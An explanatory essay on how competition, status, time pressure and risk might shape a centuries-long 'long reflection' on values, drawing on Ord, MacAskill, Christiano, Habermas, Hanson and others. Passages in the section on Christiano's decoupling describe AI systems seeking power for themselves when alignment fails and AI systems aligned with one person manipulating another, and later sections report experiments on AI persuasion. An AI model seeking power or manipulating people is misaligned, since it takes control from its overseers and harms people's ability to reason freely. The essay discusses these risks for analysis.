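# Social conditions for a long reflection: competition, status, time pressure and risk

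## The long reflection and the four conditions in question

The long reflection is a proposed period, lasting centuries or far longer, in which humanity, safe from catastrophe, works out what is valuable before taking steps it cannot reverse. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord have promoted the idea since the late 2010s, and its best-known statement is in Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), which is mainly about threats to human survival. The usual example of an irreversible step is settling other stars, because a civilisation that had spread its moral mistakes across a galaxy could hardly undo them.

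Much of the debate has been about whether humanity should attempt such a pause, and whether it could. Another question is how the people doing the reflecting should live. They could be rivals or colleagues, win esteem for good arguments or work in obscurity, and face a deadline, danger, or neither. Any of these conditions might change what they conclude, and it is not obvious in which direction.

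### Three stages and a very uncertain length

The three stages of Ord's strategy for humanity are reaching existential security, the long reflection, and achieving our potential. Existential security is a state in which the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin is low, though not necessarily zero, and stays low. *What is existential security*, a summary with long quotations from Ord's book, gives his calculations. At a constant risk of 1% per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average. If the risk starts at 1% and then falls by a tenth each century, the chance of surviving every century is (1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.009) × (1 − 0.0081) × …, which comes to about 90% even over an unlimited number of centuries.

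The second stage has ranked aims, which the blog post *Reading List Preview* (2022) quotes from the book. Ord hopes to find the true answer to which future is best, if moral questions have true answers. Failing that, he would accept the answer people would converge on under an ideal process of reflection (philosophers dispute whether there is any single such answer). If even that is impossible, he aims for the best way to reconcile the remaining views, and in a note he considers deals in which rival worldviews divide up the galaxies.

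MacAskill's version is two years older and more concrete. In the interview *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), he described a world with extinction risk near zero and far more technology and knowledge than ours, where perhaps 10 billion people debate what is valuable for 10,000 years. He wanted to keep as many choices open as possible, including which method of moral reasoning to use. He would secure in advance only things that look good on almost any view, such as greater intelligence, better understanding of the world, more empathy and more time.

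Nobody has derived a length for the long reflection, and suggestions differ by orders of magnitude. Ord's guess is "centuries (or more)". *Quotes about the long reflection*, a collection by MichaelA (2020), includes the suggestion of "perhaps tens of thousands of years" from the research agenda of the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford centre, and MacAskill's remark in another 2018 interview that it might take a million years. The EA Forum Wiki's *Long reflection* quotes the writer Wei Dai's suggestion of "thousands or millions of years". At the other extreme, the blog post *For A Deep Reflection* argues that AI-assisted reflection might achieve more in a few years than unaided humans would in 1,000.

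The length of the reflection affects which social conditions are worth worrying about. At 25 years to a generation, three centuries is 12 generations, 10,000 years is 400, and a million years is 40,000. In each case, the people who start the reflection die long before it ends, so a great deal depends on how children acquire values and whether institutions survive their founders. If it takes only five years, the same people can see it through, and the outcome depends on how they argue.

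Critics doubt that the stages can be separated so neatly. According to the EA Forum Wiki, Felix Stocker and Robin Hanson think that nearly eliminating existential risk would itself require large, irreversible decisions about space, world government and the enhancement of human minds, which are the decisions the reflection was supposed to prepare for. Ord recognized the difficulty in *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves* (2020), an essay from the same spring as the book. He asked whether people this century could write a constitution for humanity that guards against catastrophe and leaves everything else open, but he did not offer a design. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, quoted in *Long Reflection Reading List* (Aldred, 2024), suspects that reflection may be an ongoing process rather than a separate phase. If he is right, it will happen under the conditions of ordinary politics and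 economic life unless somebody arranges otherwise.

MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one option among several. His essay for the research group Forethought, *Viatopia* (2026), uses that word for any intermediate state of society from which people could steer towards a very good future. His provisional list of what such a society needs includes the ability to avoid war and other competition that leaves everyone worse off. The list still leaves room for competition between ideas, since it also includes collective deliberation in which better arguments win out over time.

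### What the four conditions are

"Competition" in this debate covers three different things.

In a *contest of arguments*, opposed sides try to refute each other, and nothing is at stake except which view stands. Two philosophers on fixed salaries who spend years attacking each other's papers are an example. *Competition for resources* is rivalry over wealth, power, members or survival. Two churches compete in this way when they try to attract the same families with better schools and music, even if they never discuss doctrine. *Selection* is the process by which some communities or ideas spread and others die out because of their effects on survival or growth. It can happen without rivals. The Shakers, an American Christian sect, required celibacy and so depended on converts and adopted children. They shrank from several thousand members in the nineteenth century to a handful, although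 nobody had refuted their beliefs.

It is easy to slide from one of these to another. Suppose that scientists catch more errors when they criticise each other's work. That is a reason to want contests of arguments in a long reflection, and no reason at all to let poor communities go under. Suppose that firms competing for customers make cheaper goods. Customers know what they paid and whether the goods work, and nobody stands in that position towards a theory of value. Selection is further off still, since a creed can spread through large families whether or not it has anything to recommend it. (Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, has a word, *decoupling*, for letting competition continue while keeping it from affecting what people conclude about values.)

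A *status reward* is esteem, rank or reputation that a person receives for what they contribute or profess. Esteem for contributing encourages people to work, while esteem for professing a view encourages them to agree. Status need not be competitive, since a community can respect everyone who meets some standard. In science, however, researchers compete for esteem because the priority rule gives credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first.

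*Time pressure* means a deadline or a cost of delay that falls on the people deliberating, not on someone else. Waiting a million years to settle space might forgo a great deal of value. In the interview that MichaelA excerpts, MacAskill took that cost seriously but still thought a million years was very little, given that the Earth has half a billion to a billion years left. Whatever the size of that cost, it would not make the people deliberating hurry.

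*Risk* is the deliberators' exposure to serious loss, whether from their own conclusions or from outside events. For example, residents voting on a flood barrier for their street could be flooded if they choose badly, but if they vote during shelling, they could also be killed however well they reason. Existential security rules out the end of humanity, but people could still lose their livelihoods and communities could still fail.

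Status, time pressure and risk often occur together, as they do in a wartime cabinet, but each can occur alone. A professor with tenure and no deadline may still write for reputation. Members of a citizens' assembly, chosen by lot and given four weekends to agree on recommendations, work under time pressure but neither gain fame nor lose money by taking part. Someone who keeps a secret diary of forbidden opinions under a dictatorship takes a serious risk but has no audience or deadline.

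In the usual picture of the long reflection, which MacAskill described on the Lex Fridman Podcast's *William MacAskill* episode, scarcity and today's urgent problems are gone. By the definitions above, this removes most competition for resources, most time pressure and most risk, but leaves argument and status. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, Ord was less sure that this calm would last. He observed that hardly anyone fights over the ideal future at present, but that this may change once people realise they could bring one about. Whoever won that debate would control everything that follows, so the debate could revive competition for resources. Ord was equally wary of too much comfort. He said participants need to find the truth, or the nearest thing to it, "rather than just stroke our own egos and have a really friendly chat".

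High rank can also keep people from being challenged. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (Wiblin, 2026), MacAskill said that a person with total power would probably reflect less well on their values, because such reflection tends to come from dealing with other people. Wiblin added that people who become rich or influential stop getting the pushback that improves their ideas.

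### Judging conclusions without an answer key

To judge whether a condition helps or harms reflection, we need some way to tell good conclusions from bad ones, and nobody has a definitive way to do this for values. Bridge designers find out when their calculations are wrong. As MacAskill pointed out to Wiblin and Harris, we get no such feedback on moral mistakes, so we can check our moral reflection only by reflecting further.

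As a partial substitute, he suggested looking at how a theory's boldest claims have aged. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, the founders of utilitarianism, argued for women's education and women's right to vote when few others did. Immanuel Kant thought women had no place in civil society. The utilitarians do much better on this test, but it judges past claims by present opinion. A reader in 1850 would have judged the same claims differently, and a reader in 2250 might too. *Reading List Preview* makes the general point that without some prior knowledge of what better morals look like, an observer can tell that morals have changed but not whether they have improved.

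Researchers therefore fall back on proxies, features that good conclusions ought to have even if bad ones can have them too.

| Proxy | How to measure it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge gained | Give a quiz before and after discussion | People can learn every relevant fact and still weigh the facts badly; whoever writes the briefing chooses the facts |
| Reasons considered | Count the distinct arguments a person can state, especially against their own view | The number of arguments is not their weight, and a skilled advocate can list objections without feeling their force |
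| Consistency | Check whether someone judges similar cases alike | A fanatic can be perfectly consistent, and an inconsistent person may be holding on to something true |
| Insensitivity to irrelevant features | Ask the same questions in a different order or wording | People who ignore everything pass; and someone has to decide what is irrelevant |
| Stability | Ask again after months or years | Indoctrination also produces stable views, and new evidence ought to move people |
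| Later endorsement | Ask people, or their successors, whether they accept the change and how it came about | The process may have shaped the judges who now approve of it |

These measures have different weaknesses, so using them together helps somewhat. A dogmatist does well on consistency, stability and indifference to question order, while someone who is swayed by each new speaker may do well on knowledge and on reasons considered. If a deadline made people's opinions more stable but left them able to state fewer arguments against their own side, it probably made them stubborn. If a condition improved both measures, that would be better evidence that it had helped people reflect.

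Ord's own standard is a demanding form of later endorsement. He told 80,000 Hours that the process should reach a consensus one would expect people in a thousand years to agree with. Later endorsement has value because the later people could have disagreed, but a society that controls schooling for a thousand years can more or less produce their agreement. The weakness in the last row of the table is therefore worst over spans that long.

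### Drift and learning

Values will change during any process that lasts for generations. *Value drift* is change in what people value through causes, such as imitation or pressure, that they would not accept as reasons. *Moral learning* is change through reasons or experience that they would accept as grounds for it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put the worry about drift to MacAskill on the Dwarkesh Podcast: if moral progress has been a random walk and the present is a lucky draw, a thousand years of reflection might throw the luck away. MacAskill replied that moral change is not in general a random walk, since many forces act on what people believe. That seems right, but some of those forces are the kind that people would disown if they saw them at work. (A true random walk would not return to an average, either. It would wander further and further from where it began.)

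The distinction sounds clean, and two cases show where it gets difficult.

A community might give up slavery because its trading partners have done so. If the partners threatened a boycott and the slaveholders gave in to save their exports, the cause was pressure, and the community may have changed its practice without changing its values. But the partners' example can also work as evidence. MacAskill mentioned to Wiblin and Harris that Aristotle defended slavery as a precondition for some people having good things in life. A neighbour that frees its slaves and continues to flourish undermines that premise, and a slaveholder who changes their mind on seeing this has learned something. One way to tell the two cases apart is to ask whether the community would return to slavery if its partners did. If it would, it had only yielded to pressure. Its grandchildren, who have grown up alongside the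 descendants of freed people and heard the arguments, might refuse, in which case drift came first and learning afterwards. Abolition was an improvement either way, so a change can be good even when its cause was bad.

The second case is a commune whose children stop believing. To the founders this looks like drift, because the children never had the experience that brought their parents there, and the outside world offers wages and entertainment. The children may say that they have learned from something the founders never had, a childhood inside the commune. The definition is ambiguous here because it depends on what "they" would accept as a reason, and "they" could be the founders or the children. Strictly, nobody need have changed their mind. The founders still believe and the children perhaps never did, so the community's values changed because one generation replaced another. Much of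 the change in a process lasting centuries would happen this way.

Some progress is still possible. If children can state the founders' reasons fairly and still reject them, their rejection is more likely to reflect learning than if they had never heard those reasons. A higher wage in town is a good reason to leave but not evidence that the creed is false, and a person who noticed that the wage had changed their belief would probably be embarrassed. The distinction is much more useful for assessing one cause at a time than for judging a whole generation.

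### Shorter processes as evidence

Nobody has run a long reflection, so evidence on these conditions has to come from situations that partly resemble one. Four bodies of evidence are close enough to be useful.

Of the four, only experiments on group discussion routinely assign people to conditions at random, so they can show that a condition caused a change of opinion. They typically last hours or days and involve strangers who will not meet again. Citizens' assemblies work for weeks or months on real public questions, often centred on a contested value, but they have a fixed end and hand their recommendations to somebody else.

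Organised science has relied on both argument and status for more than three and a half centuries, so it provides the best record of how they affect an inquiry over many generations. The main difference from moral inquiry is that experiments can contradict a scientific theory, however eminent its author.

Communes and monasteries are organized around shared values and have to pass them to new members, which some monastic orders have done for many centuries. But their members are self-selected, they live inside larger societies they do not control, and the ones with long records are the ones that survived. Most set out to preserve a founder's values rather than examine them, so a monastery that has kept its rule unchanged has achieved its aim, but this is little evidence of whether its members would have noticed a mistake.

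## The case for sheltering deliberation from rivalry

The idea that people reason best when only argument can move them is much older than the long reflection. Its best-known modern source is Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026), a German philosopher and social theorist, who found a rough model for it in the salons of eighteenth-century Europe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, he took from them the ideal of a critical discussion open to all and free of social and economic pressure, in which people treat each other as equals and try together to reach an understanding. Real salons probably never lived up to this ideal. In Habermas's account, conditions then worsened as small discussion societies grew into mass publics and ideas became goods for sale.

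Habermas later gave the ideal a stricter form, which he called the ideal speech situation. In it, people change their minds only because someone has given them a better argument. Anyone can take part and question any claim, and speakers have to mean what they say. He thought people already presuppose something like this whenever they argue in earnest, which is why it would be odd to say "you've convinced me" after giving in to a threat.

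The American philosopher Joshua Cohen (1989) turned the ideal into a test for political decisions. In *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy*, he held that a decision is legitimate if and only if free and equal people could agree to it by reasoning together. They are free when no earlier norm or authority binds them and they can act on what they decide. They are equal when the rules give everyone the same standing and wealth and power do not affect anyone's chance to contribute. The participants aim for consensus, but Cohen accepted that they may not reach it even under ideal conditions, in which case they vote.

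Both ideals exclude competition for resources as an influence on the discussion, because a speaker's money or office must not count. Both allow arguments to compete, and Habermas's version requires it, though the people challenging each other should want to find out who is right. Both also limit the role of status. Rank must not add weight to an argument, and people who profess a view for applause are not being sincere, but neither ideal forbids admiring someone for a good argument afterwards.

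Habermas and Cohen differ more on time and risk. Habermas's ideal excludes time pressure, since an agreement reached because time ran out does not show which argument was better. Cohen allows a vote when discussion has to stop without agreement. Both rule out threats, but Cohen wants participants to carry out their decisions and live with the consequences, including those of their mistakes.

Equal standing may also be harder to arrange than Cohen's definition suggests. Pottle, in *Democratic Equality Beyond Deliberation*, points out that advantaged groups supply a disproportionate share of the concepts people use in arguments, so others can struggle to make themselves understood even under very fair rules. Before the 1970s, for instance, women whose bosses harassed them had no common name for it.

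Cohen himself came to stress that such shelter may depend on power. *Josh Cohen on Deliberation and Power* (Farrell 2009) reproduces a passage in which he gives the example of firms that can move their investment elsewhere at almost no cost, and so are unlikely to reason with their workers as equals about labour standards. Deliberation may first require a rough balance of power and limits on walking away, and Cohen thought that threats and open conflict are sometimes the only answer to people who refuse to argue in good faith. He denied that this reliance on power turns deliberation into bargaining, just as a proof is still a proof if the mathematician needed an espresso to concentrate on it.

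A reader of Farrell's post objected that fear of punishment for "bad faith" can easily bias a political judgement, whereas caffeine cannot bias a proof. The objection seems right when the person making the threat also decides what counts as bad faith. It is weaker against a general rule set in advance, such as one that keeps every firm in the talks until they end.

### Christiano's argument for decoupling

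Habermas distinguished communicative action, which aims at understanding, from strategic action, which aims at getting one's way. Solum (1989) built a theory of free speech on this distinction. Christiano (2021) started from a similar distinction when he argued for separating deliberation from competition in a world with advanced AI. He used "deliberation" to mean working out what we want, learning about the world and from each other, and resolving disagreements. His examples of competition were making money, racing to build infrastructure, running political campaigns, buying advertisements and fighting wars.

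In Christiano's example, Alice and Bob are rivals who disagree about what they want. To keep up with Bob, Alice has to become the kind of person who wins fights. She has to rely on whichever AI is available first, even if she does not trust its judgement, and she will tend to pick up whatever ideology spreads best. Bob is under the same pressure. After a few decades of this value drift, both may hold values mainly because those values helped them keep pace. Christiano expected competition to become faster and more complex over the next hundred years, particularly once AI systems compete on people's behalf, and he feared this would derail deliberation.

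Alice and Bob would need more than a ceasefire to pause their rivalry. If Bob built factories during the ceasefire, he would be ahead when it ended, so they would also have to halt any economic development that could give one of them an advantage later. A pause would also shift power by making armies and AI less valuable, so whoever leads in those would resist it. Christiano did not dismiss the idea, but he thought it uncertain and distant enough that people would need something else in the meantime.

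With decoupling, Alice and Bob would go on competing while they reflected. (Pausing is the special case in which they finish deliberating before they start competing.) Suppose the rivalry leaves Alice with 60% of the world's resources and Bob with 40%. If the decoupling is perfect, the split affects how much each can do but not what they choose to do, which depends only on their reflection. If Bob had ended up with the 60% instead, neither person's conclusions about values would have been different.

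Without AI, Alice and Bob can only partly separate competition from deliberation. They can compete now and deliberate later, or leave the deliberating to their descendants, but years of fighting change people. Christiano thought AI could make the separation much cleaner. Alice and Bob would each hand the competing over to AI systems, which would earn money, fight if necessary and keep their owners safe. Alice's own efforts would add so little to those of her systems that she would lose nothing by spending her days thinking. Once she had a clearer idea of what she wanted, she would tell her systems what to use their influence for.

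The plan assumes intent alignment, meaning that an AI system tries to do what its owner wants. It also assumes that Alice's systems are competent enough to compete successfully with everyone else's and to protect her from the harmful effects of that competition. If alignment fails badly, Alice's best way to compete may be to build systems that seek power for themselves, and in the long run she will be competing with them too. The values that shape society would then be whatever the most capable systems happen to pursue.

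Delegation does less about status. An AI system can earn Alice's income, but much of what people say serves to make them look clever or loyal and to attract friends and partners. One commenter asked Christiano what would happen to thinking and discussion once AI took over the competition that now motivates so much of both. Decoupling as he described it deals with wealth and power, and it is not clear that anyone could delegate the wish for esteem. (He also worried about losing competition as a check on bad thinking, though on balance he still favoured decoupling.)

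### Ord's version

Ord's most recent account of the long reflection, given in a reply to Wei Dai, is much less engineered. Dai had proposed a "long self-correction" because he thought humans are too flawed for more thinking time to be the main remedy. *The Long (Self-)Correction* (Dai, 2026) lists eight flaws, including treating morality as a status game, caring a great deal about power and rank, and being easy to manipulate. People would bring these three flaws with them into a sheltered process.

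Ord agreed with most of this. In the discussion under *The Long (Self-)Correction*, he described the long reflection as a continuation of the messy process by which philosophy, politics, civil society and religion have improved human morality over thousands of years. He would not give it a formal structure. Philosophy had none over the last three thousand years, and he thought formalising the process could make it more likely to get stuck.

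Ideally, the long reflection would last thousands of years. He put the upper limit at millions, after which delay would start to lose appreciable fractions of the future. Christiano's rough estimate, that delay loses about a billionth of the future's value per year, gives a similar answer. Waiting 10,000 years would lose one part in 100,000, and waiting a million years would lose one part in 1,000. If these estimates are anywhere near right, the loss from delay is not a good reason to impose a deadline.

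During the long reflection, people would delay only radical technologies and choices, such as building superintelligent AI or spreading across the galaxy. They would hold each one back until they were sure the risk was low, had found a safer version, or had established that the risk was unavoidable. Work on ordinary technology would continue. Ord complained that critics such as Robin Hanson attack a straw man, a long reflection that bans everything new until somebody proves it safe.

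He is optimistic because humanity made its moral progress in hard conditions, when the people able and free to think about such things were often few and out of touch with each other. He argued that if we remove the traps and allow enough time, "we should get there".

This is a decent argument for patience but a weaker one for shelter. The last three thousand years were full of war, persecution, patronage and personal ambition, so we cannot tell from them whether people made progress in spite of rivalry or partly because of it. Ord can fairly reply that if a few people achieved so much under those conditions, many people with security and leisure should achieve more. That may well be true, but it is an extrapolation, because hardly any of those thinkers had security and leisure.

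Dai was also less confident that humanity could make itself secure first and reflect afterwards, since our flaws could send the process off course early, or overconfidence could end it too soon. Ord answered that traps should develop slowly enough for people to learn about and avoid them. But a slow trap could also go unnoticed, for example if each generation were only slightly more deferential than the one before.

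Ord and Christiano want similar conditions for the people deliberating, but they rely on AI to very different degrees. Ord envisaged the long reflection happening before superintelligence, with people using narrower, safer tools such as theorem provers. These tools could not run Alice's companies or defend her against Bob, so Ord needs a worldwide agreement to hold back the most powerful technologies. Such an agreement is a limited pause and has some of the problems Christiano saw in pausing. Christiano's plan avoids that agreement, but people would have to build very capable AI safely before doing most of their reflecting. It also allows less time. He had in mind ten years or more of deliberation by biological humans, perhaps up to a generation, and was not sure even this was realistic.

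### Persuasion belongs to both sides

Decoupling is harder because Alice and Bob have to talk to each other, as Christiano conceded. They need to settle their differences, and each has experiences that the other lacks. Good arguments for a view often come from people who take it seriously, and contact with other people helps to keep a person sane. But Bob can use any conversation to move Alice towards conclusions that suit him, by misleading her, playing on her fears or telling her only the facts that favour his side. This gives each of them a motive to become smarter faster than the other, and in that race either may turn to an AI system they have no good reason to trust. Christiano did not think intent alignment would solve this, because a system aligned with Bob will manipulate Alice if he wants it to.

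In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) makes the usual distinction between persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation, which deceives them. Bob's selection of true facts doesn't fit neatly into either category, because Alice can inspect everything he tells her but not what he left out.

Recent experiments give some idea of how strongly AI could influence people's views. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which covers 18,978 text conversations, reports that AI moved people's views on policy 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did. AI's effect shrank, however, from 12.9 points just after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. In the field experiment reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on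 political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), which had 3,160 participants, a chatbot that covertly argued against its users' views for eight weeks moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 point, compared with 21 points for one openly persuasive conversation.

On these numbers, a rule against only hidden influence would miss most of the effect, because most of it came from open argument, which is what Habermas and Cohen wanted. But the better argument did not clearly win. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was, that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and that listeners were largely unable to tell them apart. The participants were strangers with little at stake, and Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that nobody has yet found comparable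 effects outside such studies. Still, a long reflection would last for generations, and effects that fade within a year could still matter if the conversations continued throughout.

Christiano suggested two kinds of remedy and was not satisfied with either. Alice and Bob could deliberate apart, perhaps for a very long time, before meeting again. This protects them from each other but stops either from learning from the other. It also makes the reunion dangerous, because either may have turned hostile in the meantime and the other could not easily tell. They could share detailed records of their experiences, or each spend time in a new community built for the purpose, whose origins both could trust, though Christiano called such measures exotic.

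The other remedy is an agreement not to race ahead or manipulate, either across a whole society or within smaller communities. Christiano thought people might want to make this agreement fairly early if they increasingly suspected someone of manipulating the social contract to gain power. An agreement is also easier to reach while neither side knows who will end up with more power. But somebody has to define manipulation. Dai replied to Christiano that a sane civilisation would have many people working on this, and that as far as Dai could see almost nobody was.

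The experiments suggest that narrower rules might be easier to enforce. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had language models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, but a simple instruction to give only accurate information made them far less effective at promoting the theories. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to messages of human length at human speed, it lost its advantage over debaters who had trained against it. Other people can check accuracy and speed without guessing at anyone's motives. Neither rule would stop Bob from slowly telling Alice a careful selection of true facts, but she would have time to ask someone else.

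Any such rule also disadvantages some people. Limits on advertising hurt people with money to spend on it, and limits on shouting hurt those whose positions sound best in a shouting match. As Christiano noted, people with these advantages may try to use them while they can to prevent the decoupling of deliberation from competition.

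## The case for keeping competitive pressure

Christiano worried about decoupling because competition corrects some bad thinking. When the directors of a company talk themselves into a foolish plan, the company loses money and they have to stop. After a perfect decoupling, Alice could talk herself into one and still have her 60% of the world's resources, and she could spend all of it on something that nobody really likes.

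Other writers go further and think that a long reflection would reason badly without competitive pressure. Their argument has four steps:

1. Norms of thinking, such as what people accept as evidence and whether they may contradict their elders, decay or wander unless something corrects them.
2. In the past, selection did the correcting. Societies that thought badly lost wars, lost trade or starved, and others replaced them.
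3. A sheltered reflection would remove this selection.
4. Its conclusions would therefore be worse.

The main versions come from Larks, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, from Wei Dai, and from the economist Robin Hanson. Only Larks, in a 2022 essay, was writing about the long reflection itself. Dai was replying to Christiano in 2021, and Hanson's thesis is about modern civilisation in general. (Hanson has criticised the long reflection too, but the excerpts in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* are about the world government it would need and the risk that it would never end.)

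### How norms might wander

Dai compared beliefs to clothes, because people choose both partly to signal something about themselves. Fashions in clothing drift without getting better or worse, and Dai thought beliefs about what makes a good argument could drift in the same way. For example, clever people might show off by quoting statistics in one generation and by dismissing them in another.

New technology can also disturb norms of thinking without anyone intending it. Dai's examples were cable news and social media. A reflecting society could shield its discussions from new technology until it was ready, but Dai wasn't sure many people would choose to do this, and feared the damage done beforehand might never be repaired.

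Larks started from Richard Dawkins's view that ideas multiply by passing from person to person. Some ideas spread because they help believers survive and raise children. This would matter much less in a long reflection with little war, capped populations and no settlement of space. People would still choose some ideas by reasoning, which Larks welcomed. But other ideas would spread because they are fun to believe, make the believer look good, help a group demand resources, or stigmatise anyone who disagrees. Larks feared these causes would come to dominate.

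Larks's main, and contentious, example was that "woke" ideas had become more entrenched in universities than in private business. An academic's career depends on the opinion of colleagues, whereas an employer who hires for belief instead of ability loses money.

Larks also worried that if an economy stopped growing, people could gain only at each other's expense. They would then put their effort into political manoeuvring, and their moral arguments would become propaganda for a conclusion they had already reached, that they deserved more. Larks admitted it was unclear whether MacAskill's version of the long reflection would halt growth. Ord's version, which keeps ordinary technology going, should have less of this problem.

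Norms of thinking can differ a great deal. *What Makes Us Smart* (Henrich, 2023) describes how cultural evolution has shaped what people accept as good reasons and good evidence, including whether dreams count. People who had lost such a standard might therefore not miss it.

### War, trade and survival as correctors

In Larks's account, people who have to cope with the physical world learn from it, benefit from what they learn, and fail if they ignore it. A tribe that becomes too self-destructive can no longer hunt. War favoured groups that understood their surroundings over groups that turned inwards, and in peacetime commerce selects among firms in a similar way. Larks knew of no great advance that Japan made by using its seclusion during the two centuries when it shut out most of the world.

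The Japanese example is weaker than it sounds. Seki Takakazu was working with determinants in the 1680s, at about the same time as Leibniz. But Japan industrialised only after American warships forced it to open its ports, which is the kind of case Larks had in mind.

Dai argued that today's norms of thinking came largely from the European Enlightenment and spread because Europeans conquered some societies, while others adopted the norms to avoid conquest or to keep up with European living standards. Some groups may have found effective norms by luck, and competition then spread them. If so, people have never learned how to maintain good norms without competition.

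*Our Big Oops* (Hanson, 2025) gives the most general version of the case. Hanson thinks humanity's great advantage is the ability to copy behaviour, combined with natural selection among the cultures that result. Whether this keeps cultures viable depends on four factors, just as staying on a road depends on the car's speed, the bends, the driver's view and the steering. In the interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, he compares the state of these four factors three centuries ago with their state now.

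| | Around 1700 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures of about 1,000 people each | A few hundred national cultures, whose elites have largely merged into one |
| Strength of selection | War, famine and disease soon finished off a culture that went wrong | Cultures hardly ever die, and differences in birth rates take centuries to act |
| Speed of outside change | The world doubled in size about every 1,000 years | The world economy doubles in under 20 years |
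| Internal drift | People tried to do things as their parents had | Activists and youth movements set out to change culture |

Hanson worries about norms that a whole society enforces together, such as those on marriage, schooling or regulation, because only competition between societies can test them. He is not worried about things that people can vary on their own, such as business methods, where he sees record rates of innovation. He expects the shared norms to drift both in a random walk and in a predictable return to habits that selection had suppressed, such as laziness and living for the present.

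Hanson's main evidence is falling fertility. If present trends continued, he argues, the world's population would peak and shrink, innovation would stop, and small religious groups with large families would eventually make up most of the population. The Amish, for example, number about 400,000 and double every 20 years. At that rate there would be 410 million in two centuries and 13 billion in three. Hanson admits that the projection is naive, and it leaves out everything else that could change in 300 years.

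Hanson's own account of history also complicates the idea that selection works as a corrective. In *Our Eight Great Contests*, he says that farming-era empires rose and fell on a cycle of about 300 years, apparently often because their own norms decayed. Constant war did not stop this decay. Selection replaced a failing empire with another one. A long reflection that covered the whole world would have no neighbours to replace it, so adding danger or hardship would not recreate the process Hanson describes. Recreating it would also require many separate societies, some of which would have to fail.

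### A small model of drift

A little mathematics shows why even weak correction matters over long periods. Let x be a society's position on some norm, such as how much criticism it tolerates, measured from the position that best helps a society survive. Each generation it changes to

x′ = (1 − s)x + e

where e is a random shock with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and s is the strength of selection. Suppose that x starts at 0.

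Without selection (s = 0), the shocks accumulate and their variances add, so the standard deviation of x after n generations is √n. It reaches 10 after 100 generations and 20 after 400 generations (about 10,000 years).

With selection, each generation keeps a fraction (1 − s)² of the existing variance and adds 1. The variance v stops growing when v = (1 − s)²v + 1, so it settles at 1/(2s − s²). For s = 0.1, this is about 5.3, which gives a standard deviation of about 2.3. Even for s = 0.01, the standard deviation never exceeds about 7.1.

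Hanson's point about speed also fits. If the position that best aids survival moves by 1 unit each generation, a society eventually trails it by 1/s on average, which is 10 units when s = 0.1 and 100 when s = 0.01.

But selection favours norms that aid survival, and these may be far from morally good. Suppose that the best norm is 15 units away from the one that best aids survival, and that a society starts at the best norm. With s = 0.1, selection moves the society 15 units away from the best norm and keeps it there, give or take 2.3. Without selection, its norm drifts and after 100 generations is typically about 10 units from the best one, so drift does less harm than selection. After 400 generations the typical distance under drift is 20 units, which is worse than the 15 under selection. The longer the reflection lasts, the further the norms that aid survival can be from the best ones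 while selection still does less harm than drift.

This comparison assumes that people don't notice their mistakes. Suppose instead that moral learning pulls the society towards the good norm with a strength of only 0.01. Without selection, the society now stays centred on the good norm, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. If we add selection of strength 0.1, it settles at an average of 13.6 units from the good norm, because selection pulls harder than moral learning. Nobody has measured either strength, so these numbers don't prove anything about real societies, but they do show that the case for pressure depends on people being very bad at correcting themselves.

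A culture sheltered from competition would not necessarily drift without limit. In *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026), individuals filter new ideas by how well they fit what they already believe, which draws cultures towards stable states that last until a rapid transformation. Because this pull is towards coherence, it could hold a society in an echo chamber just as easily as in a good set of norms.

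### Whether sheltered societies backslide

Christiano told Dai that he saw little evidence of widespread, permanent backsliding. He also said that threats of violence and failures of property rights seem essential to many scenarios in which societies backslide a lot. Soviet genetics under Stalin is a good example. Trofim Lysenko's false theories kept their official standing for decades partly because his critics could lose their jobs or go to prison. Decoupling is supposed to give everyone secure property and a good standard of living, so many of history's worst cases may be weak evidence about a sheltered society.

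He conceded that Communist China might be a counterexample, since it may have become unstuck only because it was failing to solve basic material problems. If its people had been comfortable, they might have stayed stuck for much longer.

Dai pointed to severe backsliding at the time, but did not claim direct evidence of permanent backsliding, which would be hard to get without seeing the far future. In local policy debates, people had begun to weigh arguments by the speaker's race and sex. Several people close to Dai, including one Dai had trusted with a great deal of money, had become certain that the 2020 American election was stolen, and Dai could not change their minds.

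These examples show that intelligent people can get stuck, but they are poor evidence that shelter is what makes them stuck. They come from a society full of competition for votes, audiences and academic posts, and some of that competition probably helped the bad ideas along. Dai's claim was about strong pressure "of a certain kind", so Dai could reply that this was the wrong kind. Then the argument needs an account of which kinds work, and neither Dai nor Larks gives a full one. (Communes that lose their founders' values might be better cases of drift under shelter.)

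Christiano thought he and Dai differed mainly in degree. The optimistic view is that a few people will go wrong and competition usefully weeds them out, while the pessimistic view is that nearly everyone will go wrong and only competition makes progress possible. An even bleaker possibility is that everyone would eventually go wrong, and people would have to keep splitting into groups and relying on selection among them.

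Dai and Christiano each estimated how much of the future's potential value humanity will lose through bad deliberation. Dai thought it was "easily" more than 50%. Christiano guessed 10% from easy failures, which the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10% from hard ones. He thought competitive discipline might halve the easy losses but would do little about the hard ones, so on his figures it might save about 5% of the future's value. That is an enormous amount, but 15% would still be lost, and the estimate excludes whatever competition itself destroys. These numbers are opinions that neither of them derived from anything, and they are useful mainly for showing how much two careful people can disagree after discussing the same considerations.

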